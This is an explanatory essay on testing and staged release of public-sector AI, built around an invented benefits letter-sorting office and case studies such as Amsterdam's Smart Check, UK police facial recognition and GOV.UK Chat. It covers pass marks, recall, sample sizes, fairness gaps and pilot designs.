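Suppose the letter office starts with one team, which handles 1,000 letters a month, and plans to run the pilot for three months. The team likes the tool, so its manager extends the pilot to let staff keep using it while an analyst writes up the results. A second team asks to join, then six more. A year later the tool sorts 8,000 letters a month, about 400 of them urgent, still as a pilot, and the office has stopped teaching new staff to spot urgent letters themselves. Nobody decided to launch the full service, because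 each extension seemed too small to need a checkpoint and took place under the original approval.

In such cases, CDDO treats anything that falls short of its seven commitments as "an experiment" that has to stay in a controlled environment. This rule does not help much if the manager who runs the experiment also judges whether the environment is controlled. An expiry date is more reliable. The office could approve the pilot for three months or 3,000 letters, whichever comes first, and have the software stop sorting then unless the senior responsible owner signs a new approval. The letter office could tolerate a useful tool occasionally stopping because someone was on holiday, since its staff would go back to reading the post in order of arrival.

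### One checkpoint at the letter-sorting office

Suppose the office has avoided this trap and reached the live checkpoint. The team presents test results on 800 old letters labelled by two experienced caseworkers. It also presents a dashboard from the beta, an on-call rota, and the log of a rehearsal in which staff took 25 minutes to switch off the model and put the letters back in order of arrival.

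A member of the assurance board asks how many of the 800 letters were handwritten, and the answer is none. The team had chosen typed letters because their text was easier to extract, and the teams in the beta happened to handle letters that claimants had uploaded as typed files. But 3,000 of the office's 20,000 letters a month are handwritten. If 5% of those are urgent, the same share as in the post as a whole, the evidence does not cover 150 urgent letters a month. The gap also matters for the equality duty, because people who write by hand may be more likely than other claimants to be older, disabled or without internet access.

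When assessors find a gap that does not seem critical in a service assessment, they rate the point amber, and the service can go on to the next phase while the team fixes it. DfE's *Manage actions from an assessment report* gives teams three months to do this. DWP's *Preparing for an assessment* also says "usually up to 3 months", and adds that a service with a red rating, for critical issues, stays in its current phase.

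It is better here to restrict what the model does until the evidence exists, which CDDO allows through its "limited live" decision. With only a deadline, the model would sort about 450 urgent handwritten letters during those three months, and nobody would know how many it had missed.

The senior responsible owner therefore approves the model for typed letters only. Scanning staff put the handwritten letters in a separate tray, and a caseworker skims them for urgency every morning. With 21 working days in a month, the caseworker has about 143 letters to skim each day, which takes an hour at 25 seconds each. The caseworker's notes also supply the labels that the team lacked. After two months the team will have about 300 urgent handwritten letters and can compare the model's marks with the caseworker's. A named analyst must report the result by an agreed date. If the report is late, the caseworker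 keeps skimming the handwritten letters, and the model does not start sorting them by default.

### The cost of waiting

Officials who have been through such reviews may object that the reviews delay services people need. CDDO shares this concern, since the failure it sees most often is departments deploying nothing. The risk toolkit similarly treats fear of unknown risks as a barrier to adoption. CDDO therefore writes the rules down, so that caution is no longer "a default veto", and offers pre-approved routes for common R1 and R2 uses.

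These routes don't help an R3 system such as the letter sorter, which can also need a lot of paperwork. CDDO's *AI Assurance Questionnaire v4.3*, which builds on the Home Office's approach, has 47 questions for every system, another 95 for high-risk systems and 4 for generative AI. That makes 142 questions for a high-risk letter sorter that generates no text. The uses that wait longest also tend to be the ones that could help people most, since a tool that finds someone about to lose their home does more good than one that searches leaflets.

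In the letter office, delaying the launch could well do more harm than using a mediocre model. Suppose letters now wait ten working days and staff would read any marked letter on the day it arrived. The 1,200 marked letters are 6% of the post. If staff read these first and work at the same pace, the average wait for the rest rises to 10 ÷ 0.94, or about 10.6 days. So even if the model found only half of the urgent letters, 500 people a month would get help about ten days sooner, while the other 500 with urgent letters would wait just over half a day longer.

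That calculation depends on staff still reading every letter at the same pace. If managers planned to cut the team at launch, or if caseworkers began to assume unmarked letters could wait, a missed letter could go unread for weeks. The losses might also fall mainly on one group, such as people who write by hand. The board should concentrate on these risks. It could check the staffing plan in an afternoon, and the office closed the handwriting gap without delaying the typed letters.

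Part of any delay comes from scheduling rather than the need for evidence. If a team finishes its work the day after a monthly board meeting, it waits four weeks for a decision and learns nothing from the wait. A department could promise an answer within ten working days and let two or three board members decide between meetings.

### Whether checkpoints improve services

Nobody appears to have compared AI services that went through checkpoints with similar services that did not, so there seems to be no direct evidence that checkpoints lead to better services. Chakraborty proposes a four-part scheme for checking public sector AI before and after launch, but presents it as the design stage of a research programme and has yet to evaluate it. The South Wales case shows that an authority can break the law by failing to ask a question that a good reviewer would have asked, but it does not show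 that reviewers usually ask that question.

The long history of service assessments may not be a better test. Assessments have been compulsory for 12 years, according to Civil Service World's *GDS to reinvent Service Standard* (2026), and GDS considers the standard a successful baseline for quality, but GDS also runs the standard. A fair comparison would also be difficult, because the services that need an assessment differ in kind from those that do not.

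GDS also criticises departments for often treating the standard as a single test to pass rather than as part of running a service. Its *Evolving the Service Standard for the future of public services* (2026) sets out a plan to move from a "static, assessment-led model to a living system" that supports a service throughout its life. This work is at an early stage. The criticism also applies to AI checkpoints, since a team can prepare excellent evidence for the board and then never look at it again.

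Departments could collect better evidence with little extra work. CDDO already asks them to log the decision at every checkpoint. If they also recorded what the reviewers found and what the team changed in response, they could later compare those entries with the faults that appeared in live service. A log of fifty approvals and no changes might mean that the teams did excellent work or that the reviewers did not check it carefully. To find out which, the department could give the reviewers evidence with a deliberate gap, such as test letters that are all typed, and see whether they notice.

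## Setting pass marks and testing against them

Reviewers at a checkpoint can judge a test result only if they know the pass mark. A public body should write down its pass marks before it sees any results, because a team that has just measured 81% can easily convince itself that it had been aiming for 80%. The testing framework in *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* places this work in the planning stage, when the team records its performance targets and the highest error rate it will accept.

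### The default floors

CDDO sets default minimum standards, or floors, for four measures. They become stricter with each risk tier.

| Measure | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy: correct outputs on test cases with known answers | At least 70% | At least 85% | At least 92% | At least 95%, with a confidence interval |
| Largest gap in accuracy between protected groups | 15 points | 10 points | 5 points | 3 points, with a rationale |
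| Unsupported claims on representative prompts | At most 10% | At most 5% | At most 2% | At most 1%, with a check of citations |
| Correct refusals of unsafe or out-of-scope requests | At least 80% | At least 90% | At least 95% | At least 98%, on a set of hostile prompts |

Departments may set stricter figures, but they need the AI governance board's approval for looser ones. A service below the lower threshold must pause, one in the amber band must fix the problem, and one above the green threshold may operate.

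That rule needs two thresholds for each measure, and CDDO gives only one. An R3 office knows that it must pause at 91% accuracy, but not whether 93% means "operate" or "fix", so it has to choose the upper threshold itself.

The last two measures are for systems that write text. The letter sorter only marks letters, so the invented office can record those measures as not applicable. That leaves accuracy and the accuracy gap, and the sorter could pass both while missing many of the letters it is meant to find.

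### Accuracy when urgent letters are rare

Suppose caseworkers labelled every letter from one month of the office's post, so that the office knew the correct answer for all 20,000.

| | Marked urgent | Left unmarked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 812 | 188 | 1,000 |
| Not urgent | 388 | 18,612 | 19,000 |
| Total | 1,200 | 18,800 | 20,000 |

The model classifies 812 + 18,612 = 19,424 letters correctly, so its accuracy is 97.1%. That is above even the R4 floor of 95%, yet 188 urgent letters stay in the ordinary queue. A model that never marked a letter urgent would classify all 19,000 non-urgent letters correctly, so it would score 95% and also meet the R4 floor.

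Two other measures show the difference. Recall is the share of target cases that the system finds, here 812 ÷ 1,000, or 81%. The model that never marks anything has a recall of zero. Precision is the share of the system's marks that are correct, here 812 ÷ 1,200, or 68%.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of letters in the test set. With equal numbers of urgent and non-urgent letters, the same model would score 89.6%, the average of 81.2% and 98.0%, and fall below the R3 floor. CDDO asks for a "golden / held-out set" but does not specify the mix of cases, so the same model could pass or fail depending on which cases the team chose.

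The floor for gaps between groups has the same weakness. For example, a group might send 5% of the post, or 1,000 letters a month, of which 50 are urgent. If the model marked none of them as urgent, its accuracy for the group would still be 95%. All 1,200 marks would then fall on other people's letters, for which its accuracy would be 97.2%. The gap of 2.2 points is within even the R4 limit, although the model would have missed every urgent letter the group sent.

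The office should therefore also compare recall between groups. The testing framework's example of a fairness measure makes the same comparison in another form, using the false negative rate (the share of cases missed) for two groups.

### Weighing the two kinds of error

The model gives each letter a score and marks it as urgent if the score is above a threshold that the office chooses. A lower threshold finds more urgent letters but also wrongly marks more of the others. Suppose a lower threshold would find 900 urgent letters and wrongly mark 1,600 others. Recall would rise to 90%, precision would fall to 36%, and accuracy would fall to 91.5%, below the R3 floor. The office would have to pause the model at this threshold, even though it would find 88 more urgent letters than the higher threshold, which the office could run.

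The consequences of the two errors are a better guide. Staff read every letter anyway, so a wrong mark mainly moves a routine letter ahead of others. If letters would otherwise wait ten working days, the lower threshold lengthens the average wait for unmarked letters from 10.6 days to 11.4, but 88 more people with urgent letters get help on the day their letter arrives. That seems worthwhile, provided staff can keep up. The number of marked letters would grow from 57 to 119 a day, and two in three marks would be wrong. Much of the benefit would be lost if some marked letters waited until the next day or if staff stopped trusting the marks.

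The office might find that its staff can read only 60 marked letters on the day they arrive, which rules out the lower threshold for now. It could then require the tool to achieve a recall of at least 75% while marking no more than 60 letters a day, though the 75% is a judgement. Finding even half of the urgent letters would be better than reading everything in order of arrival, but officials might reasonably decide that a tool that missed more than a quarter of the urgent letters would give staff false confidence.

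In other services, wrong marks do more harm. If a fraud model's mark suspends a payment, a wrong mark could leave a family without money for rent, so that service needs high precision. The general rule is to mark a case when the probability that it is a true one, multiplied by the harm of missing it, exceeds the probability that it is not, multiplied by the harm of a wrong mark. If one miss is as bad as nine wrong marks, the office should mark any letter with more than a 10% chance of being urgent. This works only if the scores are accurate probabilities, so that about one in ten of the letters scored at 10% is urgent. People who know what happens to claimants should set the ratio between these harms, because data scientists have no special knowledge of them.

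### How many letters a test needs

Only the urgent letters in a test count towards recall. The usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(recall × (1 − recall) ÷ number of urgent letters). With 200 urgent letters and a recall of 81%, this is about 5 points either way, a range of roughly 76% to 86%. About 95 in 100 ranges calculated this way would contain the true recall.

A random sample of 800 letters, the number the team brought to the live checkpoint, would include only about 40 urgent ones. The margin of error would then be 12 points, so a result of 81% could not show that the model meets a pass mark of 75%. Whoever sets the pass mark should therefore state whether it applies to the measured figure or to the lower end of the confidence interval. Using the lower end is safer for claimants because a model that falls short is less likely to pass by luck, but it requires a larger test. CDDO asks for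 a confidence interval only at R4, although an R3 service can also pass by luck.

One letter in 20 is urgent, so the office would have to label 4,000 randomly chosen letters to find 200 urgent ones. If a group sends 5% of the post, only one letter in 400 is both urgent and from that group, so to find 200 of those the office would have to go through 80,000 letters, or four months' post.

Comparing two groups takes even more letters, because both figures are uncertain. With 200 urgent letters from each group, the office would know the gap in recall only to within about 8 points, so it could easily miss a real gap of 5. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 470 urgent letters from each group. If the office sampled letters at random, it would need 188,000 of them, more than nine months' post, to find that many urgent ones from the smaller group.

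Oversampling, which means including more of the rare cases than a random sample would, reduces this work. If the office has records of who belongs to the group, it can draw letters from that group alone and label 4,000 to find the 200 urgent ones. It can also search old files for people who later received an emergency payment or a safeguarding visit, since their letters are more likely to have been urgent.

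But searching for urgent letters can distort the result. If the team searches for the word "eviction", it will collect letters that are also easy for the model to identify. Using old records of emergency payments has a similar problem, because those payments were made only where somebody noticed the need. The worst method is to collect urgent letters only from those the model has already marked as urgent, which guarantees a measured recall of 100%. The office should use several search methods and add a random sample to pick up urgent letters the searches miss.

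The team must also correct for the changed mix when it calculates precision. In a test set with 200 urgent letters and 800 others, the model's usual error rates would lead it to find about 162 urgent letters and wrongly mark about 16 others, a precision of 91%. The real post has 19 non-urgent letters for each urgent one, compared with four in the test set, so the team should count each wrong mark 4.75 times. That brings precision back to 68%. Recall needs no correction as long as the urgent letters in the test resemble urgent letters in general.

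### How the threshold changes the fairness result

Moving the threshold can also change which groups the errors affect. *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (Alsayed, 2026) assigns a face recognition system to one of five states, from "deployable" to "blocked", according to its threshold. It covers thresholds from 0.20 to 0.90 and builds on earlier tests with a dataset of faces from different demographic groups. The system is blocked below 0.35 and deployable above 0.78. However, the paper describes the pattern of errors in each range only in words, so readers cannot check where the boundaries should lie.

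Alsayed gives figures for three versions of a model. One attempted repair lowered accuracy from 78% to 75% and did not narrow either gap in error rates between groups. Alsayed still places that version in a milder state than the original, because the combined score used to assign states also rewards agreement between fairness measures. A public body that used such a score as its pass mark could approve a system that had become worse for the people it affects.

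The figures from Alsayed's earlier tests are weak evidence. In *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026), the accuracy gap between groups falls from about 17 percentage points to 7 as the threshold rises, while the gap in missed matches grows. However, the groups are based on the first letters of people's names, and some results are arithmetically impossible. One group's error rates of 5% and 3% imply an accuracy of at least 95%, but its reported accuracy is 90%.

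The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, has stronger evidence. Its *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports tests of the software that searches the Police National Database. The tests used photographs of 401 volunteers and a reference set of about 180,000 images. The table shows how often the software found the right person when that person was in the set, and how often it returned someone else when the person was not.

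| Group | Right person found, threshold 0.9 | False match, threshold 0.9 | Right person found, threshold 0.8 | False match, threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 97.9% | 0% | 99.4% | 4.0% |
| Black | 86.9% | 0% | 99.2% | 5.5% |
| White | 91.3% | 0% | 98.7% | 0.04% |

At a setting of 0.9, nobody had a false match, but the software missed Black people far more often than Asian people. At 0.8, it found nearly everyone in all three groups, but false matches were over 100 times as common in searches for Black people as in searches for White people. For Black women, the false match rate was 9.9%. A test would favour 0.8 if it compared only missed matches and 0.9 if it compared only false ones, so the police have to decide which error matters more before they can call either setting fair. The laboratory points out that a false match affects the person whose stored photograph comes up,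 who could become a suspect.

A fairer setting can also make a system less useful. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold after an earlier review found bias in the facial recognition software. The share of searches that produced possible matches fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the council reversed the change the following month. It would have been better to set limits for both bias and usefulness at the start, and to look for other software if no threshold met both. The Home Office later bought a replacement, which it says can run at settings with no significant demographic variation.

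A finding of "no significant variation" can mean that groups fare alike or that the test was too small to detect a difference. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) considers another system equitable at a threshold of 55, but not at 50, with a watchlist of 18,000 people. At 55, even a watchlist ten times as long produced only seven false alerts. They involved three people, two Black and one Asian, and the laboratory acknowledges that this is too few to reveal a difference between groups. A stricter pass mark would require the whole margin of error around the gap between groups to lie within the limit. The letter office could apply this pass mark to recall, fix the threshold before the fairness test, and repeat the test whenever the threshold changed.

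### Repeated runs for generative systems

A language model that answers claimants' questions may not give the same answer to the same question each time, unlike a small classifier such as the letter sorter, which normally gives the same text the same score. One correct answer from the model therefore does not show that the next person will get one too. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Humanity's First Exam*, using 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants, and 18 models answered each question six times.

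The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers then estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four questions in a family four times. The same models averaged 86% on that measure.

Most of that drop comes from the variants. When the researchers required four correct answers to the same question, the five models still scored between 94% and 98%. Requiring success on four such questions at once lowers the figure to the mid-eighties, and multiplication accounts for nearly all of that fall, since 0.955⁴ is about 0.83. Kelly and colleagues did not test people on the variants, but people would probably find the stricter test hard too. Human volunteers were right 91% of the time on the original questions, and if their mistakes were independent, they would get all four questions in a family right only 68% of the time.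 The researchers chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the results are not error rates for ordinary use.

The experiment is still a good pattern for a public body to copy. Suppose the office wants an assistant to answer questions about benefits. It could take 200 real questions, write each in three ways and run each version five times, which gives 3,000 answers. Caseworkers would need 50 hours to mark them at a minute each. To save time, the office could repeat only the questions where a wrong answer might cost someone money.

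The pass mark has to state the number of runs. If an assistant is right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly five times in a row, but only a 67% chance of doing so 20 times in a row. A public body needs both figures, because the single-run figure shows how likely one claimant is to get a wrong answer and the repeated figure shows whether people with the same question get the same treatment.

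Repeated runs cannot replace a wide range of questions. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model got wrong every time. More runs would only have confirmed those failures. To be 95% confident that an R3 system meets the 2% limit on unsupported claims, the office would need to run about 150 different prompts and find no unsupported claims. Running 30 prompts five times each would not give the same confidence.

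### The existing process as a pass mark

A public body could instead require a system to do at least as well as the process it would replace. This is attractive because claimants will get the old process if the system is not launched. It also avoids holding software to a standard that no office has ever met.

The letter office would have to decide which process to compare the model with. Reading letters in order of arrival finds no urgent letters early, so almost any model beats it. A fairer comparison is with a caseworker who skims every letter as it comes in. At 25 seconds each, skimming 20,000 letters a month takes 139 hours, or roughly one full-time job. If the caseworker found 90% of the urgent letters and the model found 81%, the office would need a good reason to prefer the model, such as a much lower cost or being unable to recruit a caseworker.

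The caseworker might not reach 90%. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reviews research on exam marking and finds that people mark inconsistently. In one study, 28 graders who shared a marking guide showed almost no agreement, and individuals contradicted themselves when they marked the same work again. In a British medical exam, differences in examiners' strictness alone changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results. Urgent letters may be easier to judge than students' work, but the office has to measure this. Caseworkers should skim a sample of letters at their normal speed without seeing the model's marks, and the office should score the caseworkers and the model against the same answers.

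Those answers also come from people. Suppose the labellers recognised every urgent letter but mislabelled 1% of the non-urgent ones as urgent. That would add 190 letters to the 1,000 that really are urgent, and a perfect model would appear to have a recall of only 84%. Two caseworkers should therefore label each test letter independently, and a third should settle any disagreements.

A model and a caseworker with equal recall might still fail different people. Kelly and colleagues found that models tended to do best on the kinds of question people found hardest, and worst on those people found easiest. For example, models did badly at reading text in images, which people found easy. A tired caseworker's misses might be scattered across the post, while a model's could fall mostly on people who send photographs of their letters. The office should therefore compare misses by group and by type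 of letter, and require a written justification if the model does worse than the caseworker on any group or type.

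## Limited release before full release

The letter-sorting office has tested its model on old letters that caseworkers labelled. New letters may differ from these, and tests on old letters cannot show what staff will do with the model's marks. To learn more without exposing every claimant to an unproven system, the office can run the model without using its output, try it with volunteers, send it a small share of the post, or introduce it in a few places first. Each method leaves some questions unanswered, so a public body will usually need more than one.

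### Shadow running and volunteers

In shadow running, the model processes real cases and the office records its output, but nobody acts on it. Staff in the invented office would still read the post in order of arrival, without seeing the model's marks. They would note whether each letter was urgent, and an analyst would compare their notes with the marks.

Since the marks change nothing, the office can run the model on all of its post from the first day. A month's post includes about 1,000 urgent letters, enough to measure recall to within about 2.4 percentage points. A week's post gives a margin of about 5 points. Shadow running also exposes problems that a tidy test set would miss, such as upside-down scans or a Monday backlog that the software takes until Wednesday to clear.

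A trial that hides the system's advice from staff cannot show how they would react to it. In a letter office, for example, caseworkers who could see the system's marks might start to skim the unmarked letters, or stop trusting the marks after a week with many errors. The method also needs someone to establish the right answer for every case. The letter office can do this because its staff read every letter. A fraud team that investigates only the claims a model flags will learn how many flags were wrong, but not how much fraud the model missed.

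Shadow running can also do some harm. If the model marks a letter about an eviction next Tuesday as urgent and the letter then waits ten days, the office has ignored a warning. One remedy is to give a caseworker the 57 or so letters that the model marks each day, mixed with 57 unmarked ones, without saying which are which. The caseworker reads them all, which takes about 48 minutes, and moves the urgent ones forward. The model then influences the reading order somewhat, but the caseworker's labels stay independent of its marks.

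A pilot with volunteers shows how people use a system. A researcher can watch someone ask a chatbot about childcare, misread the answer and give up, a problem that counting correct answers would miss. But volunteers differ from other users. Claimants never use the letter sorter, so its volunteers would be caseworkers, and the first to volunteer would probably be those who like new software.

### Canary release

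In a canary release, the office sends a small share of live cases to a new version and widens the share in steps. For new versions of R3 systems, CDDO specifies steps of 5%, 25% and 100%, and a switch to turn the new version off.

The small first step limits both the harm the new version can do and the evidence about how well it works. At 5%, the office sends the new version 1,000 letters a month, of which about 50 are urgent. If it finds 81% of them, the margin of error is about 11 points either way. At 25%, there are about 250 urgent letters and the margin is about 5 points.

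Suppose the old version has a recall of 81%, and each step lasts a month. The office decides in advance to pause if the new version finds 34 or fewer of 50 urgent letters at the first step, or 189 or fewer of 250 at the second. The table shows how often these rules would lead to a pause.

| True recall of the new version | Chance of a pause at 5% | Chance of a pause at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 81% (no change) | 2% | 2% |
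| 76% | 12% | 47% |
| 71% | 37% | 95% |
| 50% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

At the 5% step, the office would almost always detect a gross failure. A version with a recall of 50% would miss about 15 more urgent letters than the old one in that month, compared with 310 at full release. A fall to 71% would more likely than not go unnoticed at 5%. It would cause only about five extra misses at that step, but if the office took the lack of a visible problem as proof that the version worked and went straight to full release, it would miss another 100 urgent letters every month. At 25%, the office would probably notice a fall of ten points, but it would still overlook a fall of five points about half the time.

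The office can learn more from the same letters by also running the old version on them in shadow. Suppose that among 250 urgent letters, the new version misses 15 that the old one finds and finds 5 that the old one misses. Recall has fallen by 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the decline is probably real. If the office had tested each version on a different set of 250 urgent letters, the margin would have been about 7 points, and the same decline could easily have been due to chance.

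The fairness check has no similar workaround. A group that sends 5% of the post would contribute two or three urgent letters to the first step and about a dozen to the second. These are too few to measure fairness, so the office has to test it beforehand on a larger set of letters.

A small release also hides the effects of scale. If the office used a canary for its first launch, it would have about three marked letters a day at the 5% step, and staff would hardly notice them. At full release, it would have 57 a day. The office would find out only then whether staff can keep up, and how moving 1,200 letters a month to the front of the queue affects everyone else's wait.

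### Introducing a system office by office

A department can test whether the whole service improves, including the people in it, by introducing the system in some offices before others and comparing them. Suppose the department behind the invented office ran 12 similar offices. It could switch on the model in two randomly chosen offices each month, so after three months six would have it and six would not. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial. Analysts could compare how long people with urgent letters waited for help in the two sets of offices, and in each office before and after the switch.

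The lottery matters because managers, if they chose the order, would probably put the best-run offices first, and the model would get the credit for their good management. Comparing offices in the same month also guards against mistaking a quiet summer for an effect of the model.

This design has a weakness: its precision depends more on the number of offices than on the number of letters. Letters at one office share the same staff and local landlords, so their outcomes tend to be similar. The intracluster correlation measures this similarity. If it were 0.02, a month's 1,000 urgent letters at one office would provide only as much information as 1,000 ÷ (1 + 999 × 0.02), or about 48, independent letters. A trial in twelve offices might therefore detect a large improvement in waiting times but miss a modest one. The design also depends on keeping to the planned schedule, which may be difficult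 if a minister likes the early results and wants full release sooner.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried Smart Check, a model that screened welfare applications, first without consequences and then on live cases, and got opposite results. Normally a caseworker reviews each application and can refer a suspicious one to investigators, who may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019, hoping to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of investigations, and treat groups more fairly than its caseworkers did.

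For *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which the Pulitzer Center reprinted, journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw obtained the model and the city's documents. The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It scored applications on 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, and the city deliberately left out gender, nationality and age.

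Amsterdam defined fairness as an equal share of each group facing a wrongful investigation. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones, so by the city's definition it was biased against non-Dutch applicants. A different definition could have reversed that finding, because among the people flagged, the flag was wrong for 40% of the Dutch and 33% of the non-Dutch.

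The city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined those it flagged. The experts' findings had no consequences for the applicants, so this was in effect shadow running. The test revealed a serious bias. Applicants without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged, and those with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The city also examined its caseworkers, which few public bodies do, and found the opposite pattern, as they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

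To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants and more to Western ones among the cases that had deserved investigation, and did the reverse among the cases that had not. The gap between nationalities almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the correction widened a gap that the city did not look for, between full-time parents, who already received more wrong flags, and other applicants.

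In 2023 the city used the model to screen nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was barely better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also changed direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

Lighthouse Reports offers a partial explanation. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on benefits, so the threshold that suited the training data was probably too low for ordinary applicants. The city could have raised the threshold. Nobody has explained the reversal of the bias as convincingly.

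Some of the gap between women and men may have been chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be 18.3%. That gap of 3.3 percentage points is smaller than the margin of error of about 3.6 points. The city's actual rates could make the finding stronger or weaker. The journalists also depended on the city to run their tests and return totals, because data protection law prevented it from sharing individual records. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

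The sources disagree about whether the pilot properly compared the model with caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports wrote that the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. According to the magazine story, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* describes an official who checked the model's flags afterwards. Such a check does not show which applicants a caseworker would have picked without the model. If the city had randomly assigned half of the applications to caseworkers and half to the model, it would have had about 800 in each group to compare.

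In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he had stopped the pilot. He later said that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The project manager had wanted another 12 months of testing, but conceded that the city could not definitely say the model was not discriminating. The work had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants.

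Stopping was the right decision on that evidence, because the model had failed at its main purpose as well as on fairness. The staged approach also limited the failure to a few months of applications. But the city returned to screening by caseworkers, which it had found to be biased, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. The register lists Smart Check as out of use, but the entry still describes the model as better than staff at judging applications and includes no results from the pilot.

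### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that uses the British government's published guidance to answer questions, went through more stages and reached the public. Its makers could recruit volunteers because people choose whether to use it. A welfare department that screens every applicant cannot do this.

| Stage | Users | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial, 2023 | A dozen, then 1,000 invited | Most liked it, but accuracy was too low for GOV.UK | Improve it and test again |
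| Website pilot, from November 2024 | 10,136 | Some questions got no answer because of their wording | Let Chat ask clarifying questions |
| App pilot, 2025 | 641 | Most survey respondents found it useful but wanted faster answers | Offer it to all users of the app |
| Unpublicised launch, March 2026 | More than 7,800 by mid-May | Same performance as in the pilot | Announce it publicly |

The 2023 trial of the GOV.UK chatbot began with three internal phases in which colleagues tried to break the system. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2024) reports that when outsiders used the chatbot, it invented information in a few cases, and some users dismissed the risk of error because they trusted the GOV.UK name. The second finding could only have come from real users. The team's measures of search satisfaction were unsuitable, so it did not compare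 the chatbot with GOV.UK's ordinary search. The trial therefore could not establish whether people would have done just as well without the chatbot.

In the next stage, the team put links on selected business pages and admitted people from a waiting list. Experts from the tax authority helped score answers, according to the Government Digital Service's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024).

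The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that Chat's accuracy had risen from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% by March 2026. Assessors counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published guidance, and many of those that failed covered only part of the question. All 508 attempts to trick Chat into an inappropriate answer during the two pilots also failed.

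By the default floors that CDDO published two months later, 90% would be enough for an R2 system but not for an R3 one. The right tier is debatable. GDS stresses that Chat does not give advice, which favours R2. But one of the user questions it has published was whether there is financial help for someone unable to work, and a person who gets the wrong answer to that may never claim it.

The evidence on satisfaction is much weaker. In 2023, just under 65% of 157 survey respondents were satisfied. After the app pilot the figure was 64%, but that survey had only 45 responses, which gives a margin of error of about 14 points. Accuracy had improved a great deal, but these surveys cannot show whether users were happier. If they were not, the wait for answers, which averaged 10.7 seconds, might be one reason, since satisfaction rose when researchers simulated faster answers.

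The model behind the chatbot changed between stages. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in the 2023 trial, on GPT-4o in the website pilot, and on Anthropic's Claude models by 2026. The lessons about how people phrase questions probably still applied after these changes, but one model's accuracy score is weak evidence of how accurate the next model will be.

On 26 March 2026 the team made Chat available in the GOV.UK app without publicity. It handled more than 15,000 questions before the official launch on 14 May (Government Digital Service, *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026). The app had 563,000 registered users that month (Civil Service World, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*). About 1.4% of them had tried Chat. The unpublicised release was similar in size to a canary release, but users selected themselves by noticing the feature and opting in.

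*Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app*, published by the Government Digital Service (GDS) in August 2026, describes Chat as still "experimental" and still in the app. GDS had planned to start testing ways of putting it on the main website later in 2026, but its updates up to August describe only the app. Offering Chat through the app limits who benefits, since Computer Weekly points out that people need a fairly modern phone or tablet and that some users of assistive technology face known compatibility problems.

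### Why pilot results may not carry over

The most obvious problem is that people who volunteer for a pilot are keener than the general public. The 641 people in the app pilot had installed a test version through Apple's system for trying out unfinished apps, which few people in a crisis would do. Suppose a chatbot answers 94% of clear questions correctly and 54% of muddled ones. If volunteers ask clear questions nine times out of ten, the pilot will measure 90% accuracy. If the general public asks clear ones only six times out of ten, accuracy will fall to 78% with the same software. A team can guard against this by reporting accuracy separately for each kind of question and recalculating the total for the mix it expects after launch. This requires enough muddled questions in the pilot, so the team may have to recruit and pay people who would not otherwise volunteer.

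Limiting a release to easy cases has the same effect. The letter office's beta included only typed letters, so its results did not show how the system would handle handwritten ones. Amsterdam's training data had the opposite problem, with far too many suspicious cases.

Pilots also tend to get extra staff. While a project is new, analysts read the logs every morning and someone senior fixes problems by lunchtime. Much of the measured success may be due to their work, and they move to the next project soon after launch. The office could run the last month of its pilot with the staff it expects to have a year later, and use that month alone to decide whether to release fully.

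A short pilot can miss seasonal changes in demand. The app pilot lasted four weeks, and GDS expected the website pilot to need about the same. A tax chatbot piloted for four weeks in November is not tested in the rush before the 31 January deadline for tax returns, and a letter sorter piloted from June to August does not handle the post that follows the April changes to benefit rates. Staff habits also take time to develop. A caseworker who checks every mark carefully in the second week may have stopped doing so by the twentieth.

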